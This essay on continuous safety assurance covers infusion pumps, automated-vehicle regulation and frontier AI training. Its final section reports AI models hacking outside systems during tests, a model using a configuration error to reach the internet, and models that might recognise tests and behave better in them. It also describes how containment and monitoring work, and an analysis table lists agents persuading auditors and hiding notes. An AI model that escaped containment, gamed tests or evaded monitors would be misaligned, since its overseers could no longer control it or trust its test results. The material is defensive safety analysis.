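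Continuous safety work could fail by accumulating procedures, documents and activities that are done in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. Drew Rae and colleagues called these "safety clutter" in 2018. Repeating a useless analysis every week would be worse than doing it once, and clutter is very cheap to produce when a model can list 1,159 hazards for two dollars.

Developers can reply that they will remove tasks as well as add them, but they need a way to choose which to remove. Counting how often a task has led to a design change can be misleading. The pump's stuck-valve test may pass 50 times in a row and still be worth running, because a failure would stop the release. A weekly hazard report is a better candidate for removal if nobody would act on it whatever it contained.

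Automation creates a related problem, because engineers who once signed a document without reading it can just as easily learn to do whatever makes the automated checks pass, such as raising a limit or extending an exception. Habli and colleagues also raise the possibility that manual work on safety cases, which researchers usually treat as a weakness, may help because it forces engineers to understand their system. A tool that removed this work could also remove the benefit.

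The pump's makers could test whether their automatic checks still work by planting errors. In a copy of their records, they could change the valve's maximum flow in one place or delete the link between a hazard and its test, then see whether the build stops. Each error it missed would show them a gap in the checks. A perfect score would not prove that there are no gaps, since a build that misses 14% of such errors still has about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. Planted errors also resemble the mistakes people have already thought of, so the makers would still need regular full re-evaluations.

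### Whether frequent change adds risk

Four of the papers in Kasauli and colleagues' review discuss a conflict between flexibility and safety. Every update needs testing and careful version control, and uncoordinated changes can make software more complex over time. Updating a car can also expose its drivers to new faults, a risk they would not face if the car never changed.

This is a good argument against frequent releases, but continuous safety work doesn't require them. The pump's makers can revise their hazard analysis every week and send hospitals one update a year. They would still benefit from finding the mistakes while the design was easy to change. The danger is that they will make more changes than patients need because analysis is cheaper.

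When changes are necessary, releasing them in small batches delivers safety fixes sooner and leaves engineers fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong. Nouri and colleagues also describe two ways to limit the harm from a bad update. In shadow mode, the new software runs in the vehicle and makes decisions but does not control anything. In a canary release, a small random group of users receives the update first.

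A canary release can be too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a bad update causes one overdose per 100,000 hours of use. If the makers sent it to 10,000 pumps, each running 500 hours a month, they would expect 50 overdoses in the first month. Sending it to only 100 pumps would reduce the expected number to 0.5. This would protect many patients, but there would be a 61% chance of no overdoses, and the makers might then release the update to everyone. They would do better to watch for earlier warning signs, such as slow fault detection. They could also begin in shadow mode, although this would not show how nurses respond to the new software's alarms.

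### The safety record of civil aviation

Civil aviation became very safe under the existing system of standards and certificates. In the title of a 2014 paper, John McDermid and Drew Rae asked how systems got so safe without adequate analysis methods. If the industry became this safe with methods that experts consider inadequate, a developer might reasonably ask why it should pay for better ones.

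Aviation's safety work starts with an aircraft's requirements and continues after certification. Once an aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, investigators publish the causes of accidents, and regulators order repairs. The industry also gained better engines, simulators and collision warnings, so nobody can tell from its safety record how much any one practice contributed. But the record gives little support for doing a single analysis shortly before certification, since aviation at its best doesn't work that way. Boeing did not update its early analysis of MCAS when it redesigned the system, which led to two crashes.

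The objection is stronger against the claim that everyone needs safety builds and automatic impact analysis. Aviation achieved most of its safety record with documents, meetings and experienced people, which was possible partly because its designs change slowly. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft certified 50 years earlier, or roughly one new version every four years. A carmaker that updates its software every week would release more than 200 versions in four years, and could not give each one the review an airliner receives.

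## What assessors and regulators would have to change

A carmaker that releases 200 versions in four years can revise its hazard analysis for each one without anyone's permission. Getting each version approved is harder, because most approval rules assume that the developer finishes a product, hands over the evidence and waits for one decision.

### Why the rules favour one large assessment

A certificate covers a fixed version of a product because the evidence covers only that version. If the makers of the invented infusion pump change its detection time while an assessor is reading the test reports, the assessor no longer knows which version of the pump the reports describe. Whoever signs the certificate also has to answer for it later, and will want to see the whole argument before signing. Assessors must also be independent, and the simplest way to ensure that is to keep them away from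 the project until there is something to judge.

A safety assessment grows large when the assessor arrives at the end of development and has to learn the whole product before judging any of it. In railways and aerospace, where each software release may need a new independent assessment, the developer pays for that learning again each time.

### Assessors who review throughout

Zeller criticises "big-bang" certification, in which assessors examine everything at once before the release. He wants assessors to review the project's safety frequently, which he sees as a change of culture for certification organisations. He would add an "Independent Safety Assessor" to the Scaled Agile Framework, a scheme for coordinating many agile teams. The assessor could read the safety documents and models at any time and see the plans for each development cycle and release.

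Zeller expects that the assessor would know what the team was working on and could reserve time for the final review. Each release would still need formal approval, but the assessor would already know most of the product by then. Cârlan and colleagues would also let assessors query the live safety models instead of sending them PDFs. Cârlan works for TÜV SÜD, which carries out such assessments, so the idea has some support within the trade. Neither paper reports a trial.

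The earlier model of batching suggests that permanent assessors might save money on products that change often. With ten changes a month and a $200,000 assessment, the cheapest schedule was one assessment every 6.3 months, at a total cost of about $63,000 a month. If a permanent assessor costs $20,000 a month and can do the final check of each release for another $20,000, the cheapest interval falls to two months and the total cost falls to $40,000 a month. But for a product with only one change a month, the total would rise from $20,000 a month to about $26,000.

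### Approving changes in advance

The FDA, by contrast, can authorise future changes to a medical device that uses AI when it authorises the device itself. The manufacturer describes those changes in a predetermined change control plan, which is part of its marketing application. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

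Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The agency announced its final guidance on these plans for AI in the Federal Register's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

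A plan has three parts, which Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The table applies them to the pump's software for recognising blocked tubes.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | Invented pump |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The specific changes it expects to make | Retrain the software on new recordings from hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | Release a version only if it detects at least 95% of blockages in adults and at least 95% in children |
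| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining could help adults at the expense of children, so each group has its own limit |

The retrained version in the earlier example would have passed a single limit of 95%, because its overall rate was 96.2%. Separate limits would have stopped the makers from releasing it, because it detected only 80% of blockages in children.

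The protocol also has to specify how much testing is enough. Suppose the makers test each version on 20 blockages in children and require it to detect 19. A version with a true detection rate of only 80% would still have a 7% chance of passing. If they tried ten such versions, each on 20 new blockages, there would be a 51% chance that at least one passed. With 200 blockages and the same 95% pass mark, such a version would have almost no chance of passing. A reviewer of the plan should therefore ask about sample sizes and repeated attempts as well as the pass mark.

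The plan doesn't cover changes to the intended use. If the makers want to sell the pump for newborn babies, or fit a new valve that the plan doesn't mention, the ordinary rules apply and they may need a new submission. They generally need one to revise the plan, too. This limit is sensible because the FDA can judge a change in advance only if the manufacturer can describe it in advance, and nobody could have planned for the cleaning fluid that made the valve stick.

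The FDA reviews the protocol once. After that, the manufacturer decides whether each new version has passed and keeps records that the FDA can inspect. The independent judgement comes at the start. This works for narrow changes with measurable results, but it would be a poor way to control something like Boeing's redesign of MCAS.

Manufacturers were using these plans before the guidance existed. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later changes. Such authorisations show that the FDA will accept a plan, but not how often manufacturers use one or whether patients get safer software as a result.

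### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

The United Nations has written rules for vehicles that can do all the driving within defined conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules also cover systems that let the driver look away on a motorway but require the driver to take over in other situations. Under the safety target described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, automated driving systems should be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

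No single test could show that a vehicle meets this target on every road. The rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained at a meeting reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The automated trucks that are not designed for heavy snow can illustrate each part:

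- The safety management system is the way the manufacturer organises its safety work. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the system's full life cycle and undergo audits. An auditor might ask who can take the trucks off the road when snow is forecast, and whether that person has ever done so.
- The safety case would have to show that a truck recognises heavy snow and reaches a low-risk state. If some of the evidence comes from simulations, the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible.
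- In-service monitoring and reporting would reveal whether trucks on the road sometimes keep driving in snow, and would tell the authority about it.

National authorities decide whether to approve a vehicle. The UNECE regulation does not automatically allow driverless vehicles onto public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The rules that news reports in June 2026 described as adopted have a different legal status under each of two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes a vote on identical rules under each agreement. Members of the 1958 agreement, whose approvals generally carry over from one member to another, voted unanimously in favour. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, which has no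 mutual recognition of approvals.

In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the 1958 version a draft, with the provisional number 185. It will become a regulation after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 member countries, or at least 13, object. Officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027, so no authority could approve a vehicle under it in late 2026. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the US road safety agency is updating only its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until July 2027.

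Some of the provisions that matter most for continuous safety work are unfinished. In May 2026, the group writing the rules listed system updates and thresholds among the subjects for further work. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out that some requirements had no assessment instructions and some assessment instructions matched no requirement. Authorities could be unsure how to check the requirements without instructions, or could check them differently. Governments set up a workshop on such practical problems, which first met on 15 October.

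Monitoring is also at an early stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says safety assessment of vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational". The European Commission has presented research on possible warning signs that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The records come from human drivers, so the same measure may work less well for software that fails in other ways.

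Under one proposed addition to the guidance, manufacturers would analyse every safety occurrence after release, but the analysis need not lead to a correction. This is reasonable for a single near miss that another driver caused. But it would also let a manufacturer complete hundreds of analyses and change nothing, so an authority should check what the company did after serious occurrences.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further, with an audited management system covering a carmaker's data, change control and monitoring of AI, so that each update to an AI model would not need a new approval. Japan raised the problem that if one AI model does the entire driving task, investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its root cause. A good process for managing changes cannot fully replace tests of the new model when even its developers cannot explain its failures.

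### How UL 4600 compares

UL 4600, the voluntary standard that introduced safety performance indicators for automated vehicles, first appeared in 2020. To conform, a developer must write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and revise it when the product changes or measurements contradict a claim. The standard sets no pass mark for road tests.

| | FDA change control plan | UN regulation | UL 4600 |
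|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Optional, but binding once the FDA authorises it | Binding for approvals in countries that apply it | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| What outsiders judge | The device and the planned changes | The manufacturer's management system, its safety case and the vehicle | The safety case and how the developer maintains it |
| What happens after a change | The manufacturer releases a covered change itself | The authority may have to reassess, with thresholds still under discussion | The developer revises the affected claims and evidence |
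| Who can stop a release | FDA | The national authority | Nobody outside the company, under the standard alone |

UL 4600 comes closest to continuous safety work because the safety case stays open to revision for as long as the product is in use. But a developer can ignore the standard without breaking any law. The UN regulation has much of the same content and is backed by an authority, and a carmaker could use a safety case written to UL 4600 as a starting point for approval.

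### Whether a permanent assessor can stay independent

An assessor who joins the planning meeting every week gets to know the engineers and may start to worry about their deadlines. She may also start to help with the design. If she suggests the five-second detection time for the faster pump and hospitals later complain about false alarms, she will have to judge her own advice.

Being outside a project does not guarantee good judgement either. QinetiQ's representatives were outsiders who signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. At Boeing, an engineer authorised to act for the FAA was close enough to the project to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but the design did not change as a result.

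Some rules could reduce the danger. The assessor could raise objections but never propose designs, and could move to another project after two years. A second assessor who had not worked with the team could sign the release, though learning the product would take time and use up some of the savings. If this raised the cost of each final check in the model from $20,000 to $60,000, the total would be about $55,000 a month, still less than the $63,000 for occasional large assessments. Nobody has shown that such rules preserve an assessor's judgement over several years, so they only partly answer this objection.

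### Whether regulators have enough staff

Suppose an authority oversees 40 products and spends 240 hours assessing each one every two years. That takes 4,800 hours a year, or three assessors working 1,600 hours each. The table shows what happens if the authority instead visits each project for four hours at a time and does a 40-hour final check once a year.

| Schedule | Hours a year for each product | Assessors needed for 40 products |
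|---|---|---|
| One full assessment every two years | 120 | 3 |
| Weekly visits and an annual check | 248 | 6.2 |
| Monthly visits and an annual check | 88 | 2.2 |

Weekly visits to every project would roughly double the staff an authority needs. Monthly visits would need fewer people than the old schedule, provided they shortened the final check. An authority could also visit most often when a team is choosing the architecture or has just found a serious hazard.

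This reply addresses assessors' hours but not their skills. An assessor of automated trucks has to understand machine learning, simulation and how a company manages risk, and carmakers compete for the same people. A shortage in one country also becomes a problem for others if mutual recognition lets a vehicle approved by one authority enter other markets without further checks, because a manufacturer might apply to the authority least able to question it. The group writing the UN rules has listed mutual recognition for review, but the capacity objection is the hardest to answer for now.

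### Splitting a large change into small ones

Any scheme that exempts small changes gives developers an incentive to split up large ones. Suppose the pump's makers need a new assessment only if a change adds more than 0.2 ml to the volume calculated to flow through a stuck valve before shut-off. They want a cheaper valve that lets through 650 ml an hour instead of 500. Detection and shut-off still take 11.2 seconds together, so the change would add about 0.47 ml and require an assessment. If they introduce it in three equal steps, each adds only about 0.16 ml and is exempt.

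| Maximum flow | Calculated volume | Increase since the last change | Increase since the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ml an hour | 1.56 ml | – | – |
| 550 ml an hour | 1.71 ml | 0.16 ml | 0.16 ml |
| 600 ml an hour | 1.87 ml | 0.16 ml | 0.31 ml |
| 650 ml an hour | 2.02 ml | 0.16 ml | 0.47 ml |

Every step is below the threshold, but the last one breaks the 2 ml limit. If each version must be compared with the one the regulator approved, the second step triggers an assessment. American law has a similar safeguard. When a manufacturer asks the FDA to compare a new device with an older one that has a change control plan, the FDA uses the older device as it was before any changes under the plan.

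Comparing each version with the approved one works well for a measurable quantity such as volume. It is much harder to judge the combined effect of a new alarm sound, a different supplier and a retrained model, which might be dangerous together. Regular reviews of the whole product would catch some of these combinations.

### What a court would need to know

After an accident, a court may have to decide what the developer knew, what the regulator approved and which version was in use. These questions look simple when there is a certificate with one date and one signature, but they could be very difficult to answer when the safety case changes every day.

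The developer's unchanged copy of each release solves most of the problem if it includes the approval. That copy is a better record than a certificate for a version nobody uses any more. The data that automated vehicles must store will also help investigators establish what happened.

The legal effect of an approval is less clear. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many state lawsuits over the approved device. A court may have to decide how far this protection extends to a version that the FDA authorised only as part of a plan. It is also unclear who is responsible if an assessor saw a gap in the live records and said nothing. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* to keep responsibility and liability clear. Until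 they do, lawyers may advise engineers to write down fewer doubts, which would damage the records that assessors need.

### Conditions for a workable scheme

The authority first needs a stated baseline consisting of the exact version, intended use and safety case it accepted. Without one, neither the assessor nor a court can tell how much the product has changed. An FDA plan provides a good baseline because it starts from an authorised device.

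The developer and the authority should then agree in writing on what triggers a reassessment. For the pump, the triggers could include a new group of patients, a new serious hazard, a total change above a set limit, or more than 75 stuck valves in a month. The authority should also check a sample of the changes the developer considers harmless. If the developer has misjudged one of 40 changes, an assessor who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it, so sampling cannot replace a full review at fixed intervals.

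Assessors need access to the live records, including failed tests, open exceptions and any threshold that somebody has raised. They also need time to read them, because an assessor who has access but no time will not do much better than QinetiQ did. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that people from different disciplines often struggle to follow a large safety case.

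Someone outside the company must be able to stop a release. The developer should have a quick way to appeal, and the authority needs a faster route for urgent safety fixes, since delaying them could injure patients.

An assessor's income should not depend on approving the product. The FDA charges application fees whatever it decides. A private certification body is less free to refuse if the developer chooses it, pays it and can switch to another body next time. A regulator could instead assign assessors for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on all developers. Assessors would then have no fear of losing a customer, though the regulator could still face pressure from a government that wants the product on sale quickly.

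## Frontier AI: from tests before release to safety work during training

An assessor can refuse to approve an airliner or an infusion pump. Most frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need no one's approval, so the company that builds a model usually decides when to release it. Even so, AI companies tend to train a model first and test it for dangerous abilities shortly before release, which resembles late certification.

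Developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as fixing software, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Many models then work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Nobody can specify in advance everything a model will be able to do, so developers discover many of its abilities by testing it.

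### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes have less than a week. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and the tests had also become less thorough. OpenAI's head of preparedness responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

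Automation can run a month of tests overnight, but only tests that somebody has already designed. A tester with six days has little time to design new ones. She also delivers her results close to the launch date, like the safety engineer who joined the pump project six weeks before its submission.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether testers have more time now. OpenAI published a detailed account of its new safeguards in August 2026 but did not say how many days testers had. That number would also mean less than it did in 2025, because the company now does more of its evaluation during training.

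The comparison with certification has limits. When the Financial Times published its report, safety evaluations were voluntary in the United States and Britain, and OpenAI's own safety group could only make recommendations to management. Aviation assessors can also rely on decades of standards, whereas *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Most importantly, a medical pump cannot give a patient an overdose while it is still on a workbench, but a model that can write and run code may be able to do harm during training.

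### Why a gate at release comes too late

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR accepts that testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars and toys, but argues that a powerful AI model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while the company uses it internally.

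METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but once the model exists, somebody can steal it even if training stops. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast their models' abilities, test for dangerous ones at least before widespread internal use, secure and monitor the models, and publish their policies for unreleased models. It still considered tests before release necessary.

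Some companies already had written plans to do more than test models before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes plans for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. It required safeguards before deployment for models that reached the lower level, "High", but required them during development as well only for models that reached the upper level, "Critical". Such a threshold triggers safeguards only after somebody has found that a model may have crossed it.

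METR's warning about models with unintended goals was largely a prediction in 2025. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That month, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth case in September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

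On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". How many incidents the public hears about depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

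In each of the incidents above, the trouble began while a company was testing or training a model, so a decision about public release came too late to prevent it. This strongly supports METR's central point. But the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, which complicates the advice to test earlier. Testers who want to measure a model's hacking skills have to give it something to hack, and they need containment at least as good as the training team's.

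Internal use can also reveal what the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while employees who give the model 100,000 tasks should expect to see it ten times. Employee use is therefore also a test, even if no one calls it that, so the monitoring has to be ready before employees start using the model.

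Tests before release still catch some problems. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

OpenAI responded to the July breach by changing how it trains models. It announced a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. Developers would then have to justify the next stretch of training long before they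 had a product to release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) outlines the guidelines. Under them, the developer reviews the training tasks and the automatic graders that score them, because a faulty grader can reward cheating. It studies earlier runs, contains and monitors the model, and measures alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. It avoids training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, because doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions.

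Staff also record their disagreements and hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. This helps guard against confirmation bias. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. The company must be able to pause it and return to an earlier version of the model. After an incident, the company looks for the root cause and publishes what it finds.

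Mowshowitz would count an attempt to do harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He is right, for the same reason that the pump's makers should count stuck valves as well as overdoses. He also doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The list is mostly sensible precautions, and a safety case must also include an argument that they are enough.

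In OpenAI's monitoring, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces. If they find something suspicious, increasingly expensive automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

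Since November, a system called Control Room has been able to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so making the decision now takes much longer than stopping the output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI also requires researchers to link every job that uses an agent to an approved safety case. This resembles a safety build, but the link proves only that somebody approved the safety case, and its claims may no longer be true.

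OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends more on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

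### How often to revise the argument

Unlike a pump, which stays the same until an engineer changes it, a model changes throughout training, so a safety case for a training run can go out of date within weeks even if nobody alters the plan. A dynamic safety case is one that developers keep revising as the model, its use and the evidence change. They need to decide when to review it.

Suppose a company's containment is adequate for models that solve up to 40% of a set of break-out exercises. The latest saved copy solves 20%, and the score has been rising by 5 percentage points a week. If L is the limit, s the current score, g the weekly growth and t the number of weeks a test takes, the next test must start within

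(L − s) ÷ g − t weeks.

If the test takes one week, the answer is (40 − 20) ÷ 5 − 1, or three weeks. If it takes six months, the company would have to stop training and wait for the result. Choosing a shorter test is therefore not always careless. Repeating a quick test every two weeks can be more useful than running a slow one just before release, as long as developers also leave time to look for dangers the quick test doesn't cover.

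The formula assumes steady growth. If the model starts gaining 10 points a week, it reaches the limit after two weeks, before the next test begins. The company would need a larger margin or monitoring that detects the change sooner.

Developers also have to work out which claims a change affects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies STPA to an agent that helps researchers inside an AI company and can read the company's code. The loss to prevent is the theft of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. The table shows four of the unsafe commands in the analysis.

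| Command | How it could be unsafe | Why this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The security team shuts the agent down | It acts too late | Managers want to finish an important project, and the security staff lack the authority to insist |
| Software resets the agent's memory between tasks | The reset doesn't work | The software has a bug, and nobody checks that the memory is empty |
| Software sends suspicious work to a human auditor | The auditor approves harmful work | The agent has persuaded the auditor |
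| The agent asks for access to company files | It hides notes there for later tasks | Reviewers don't check whether the files are relevant to the task |

Only one of the four involves an ordinary software fault. A developer who looked only for broken components would probably miss the manager who overrules the security team.

The analysis also provides a structure for the safety case. The top claim is that the system is safe to use in a stated setting. The claims below it cover, in turn, each loss, hazard and command, the ways each command could be unsafe, and the scenarios that could cause this. Evidence about safeguards supports the lowest claims. If the company later lets its agents keep permanent notes for longer projects, the memory reset will no longer do what the argument assumed, and engineers can follow the links upwards to find the claims they need to reopen.

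This is a demonstration on a hypothetical system, so it doesn't show how many hazards STPA would find at a real AI company. It also leaves out training and the tests before deployment, the stages when models reached outside systems in 2026. The paper cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. That pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and nobody can check whether the analysis would have prevented those incidents. Still, it suggests that an AI company could try the method with little staff time.

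### What the rules require, and when

Legal duties still depend largely on deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under Californian and EU law, applies its risk process to externally deployed models. It includes internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from evading oversight.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new tools increases the risk. The table compares this with three other approaches.

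| Rule or policy | Status | When the developer or an auditor looks again |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | At least every six months for the most capable models, and after a change that matters |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Company policy | In recurring risk reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | In annual audits from 2028 |
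| OpenAI's September guidelines | Company proposal | Before a frontier RL run continues |

Reviews at fixed intervals suit products that change slowly. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a company could finish several models between annual audits. The EU's requirement to revise a report after a significant change is more useful than the six-month deadline. But that requirement works only if the developer recognises that a change is significant, and Boeing did not when it redesigned MCAS.

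The rules are still developing. In September, California's governor signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor the model.

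OpenAI's proposal would come close to a certificate for training if it were enforced. OpenAI has left open how enforcement would work and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article from a Greek technology site. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Given these problems, a regulator could hardly use perplexity as grounds for refusing permission.

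### Whether the evidence is good enough

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The STPA paper cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance. He doubts they can make their systems secure enough or rule out a model that secretly works against them.

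A developer can partly avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. Nobody can yet show that a frontier model will never try to reach the internet, but engineers can test whether a training environment gives it a way to do so. The September incident shows that they can get this wrong too. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports OpenAI's statement that a second safeguard, a monitoring model, detected the breach.

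If containment failed in one run in 100 and the monitor missed one breach in 20, an undetected breach would happen in one run in 2,000. As with the pump's valve and its monitor, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding detection.

Even when evidence is weak, developers should write down modest safety claims rather than train without any. The danger is that a document called a safety case may contain less than the name implies. In September, OpenAI said it was still working towards safety cases. Six weeks later, it required an approved one for every research job that used an agent. The company may have made quick progress, or it may have started to use the term for a less demanding document. Outsiders could tell which if it published some examples.

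### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests and pollute less during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, and running a thousand more of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

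OpenAI's guidelines include checking for this. One way would be to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary monitored work, since a large gap would be a warning. The model's written reasoning may also reveal that it suspects a test or plans to cheat, but only while it keeps writing such thoughts down. So OpenAI measures how easy its models are to monitor, and it would make sense to stop a training run when monitoring becomes harder, even if every test result looks good.

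The problem weakens any argument that relies on good behaviour in tests. It weakens claims about containment less, because a sealed environment should contain the model whether or not the model recognises it as a test.

### What a pause costs

If only one company stops training, it may lose its lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. In 2025, it had already reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk did not increase.

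AI companies have paused work despite competition. OpenAI paused twice in three months, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic said was independent of any safety incident. But OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could hold back because it was ahead. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, and a company in second place has no lead to use.

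If every leading developer had to meet the same conditions, each would lose less ground to the others by being cautious. The objection is therefore a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't justify continuing an unsafe training run.

### Audits that become boxes

An auditor who visits once a year and reads the safety file could repeat the mistake of the railway auditors who followed paper trails. AI companies can produce such files with very little effort, because their own models can write them.

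Recent arrangements give outside evaluators more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work with some of its internal systems. Depending on the task, they can see saved copies of models, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI chose the evaluators, so the usual doubts about an assessor's independence apply. Access alone also does not let them stop a run.

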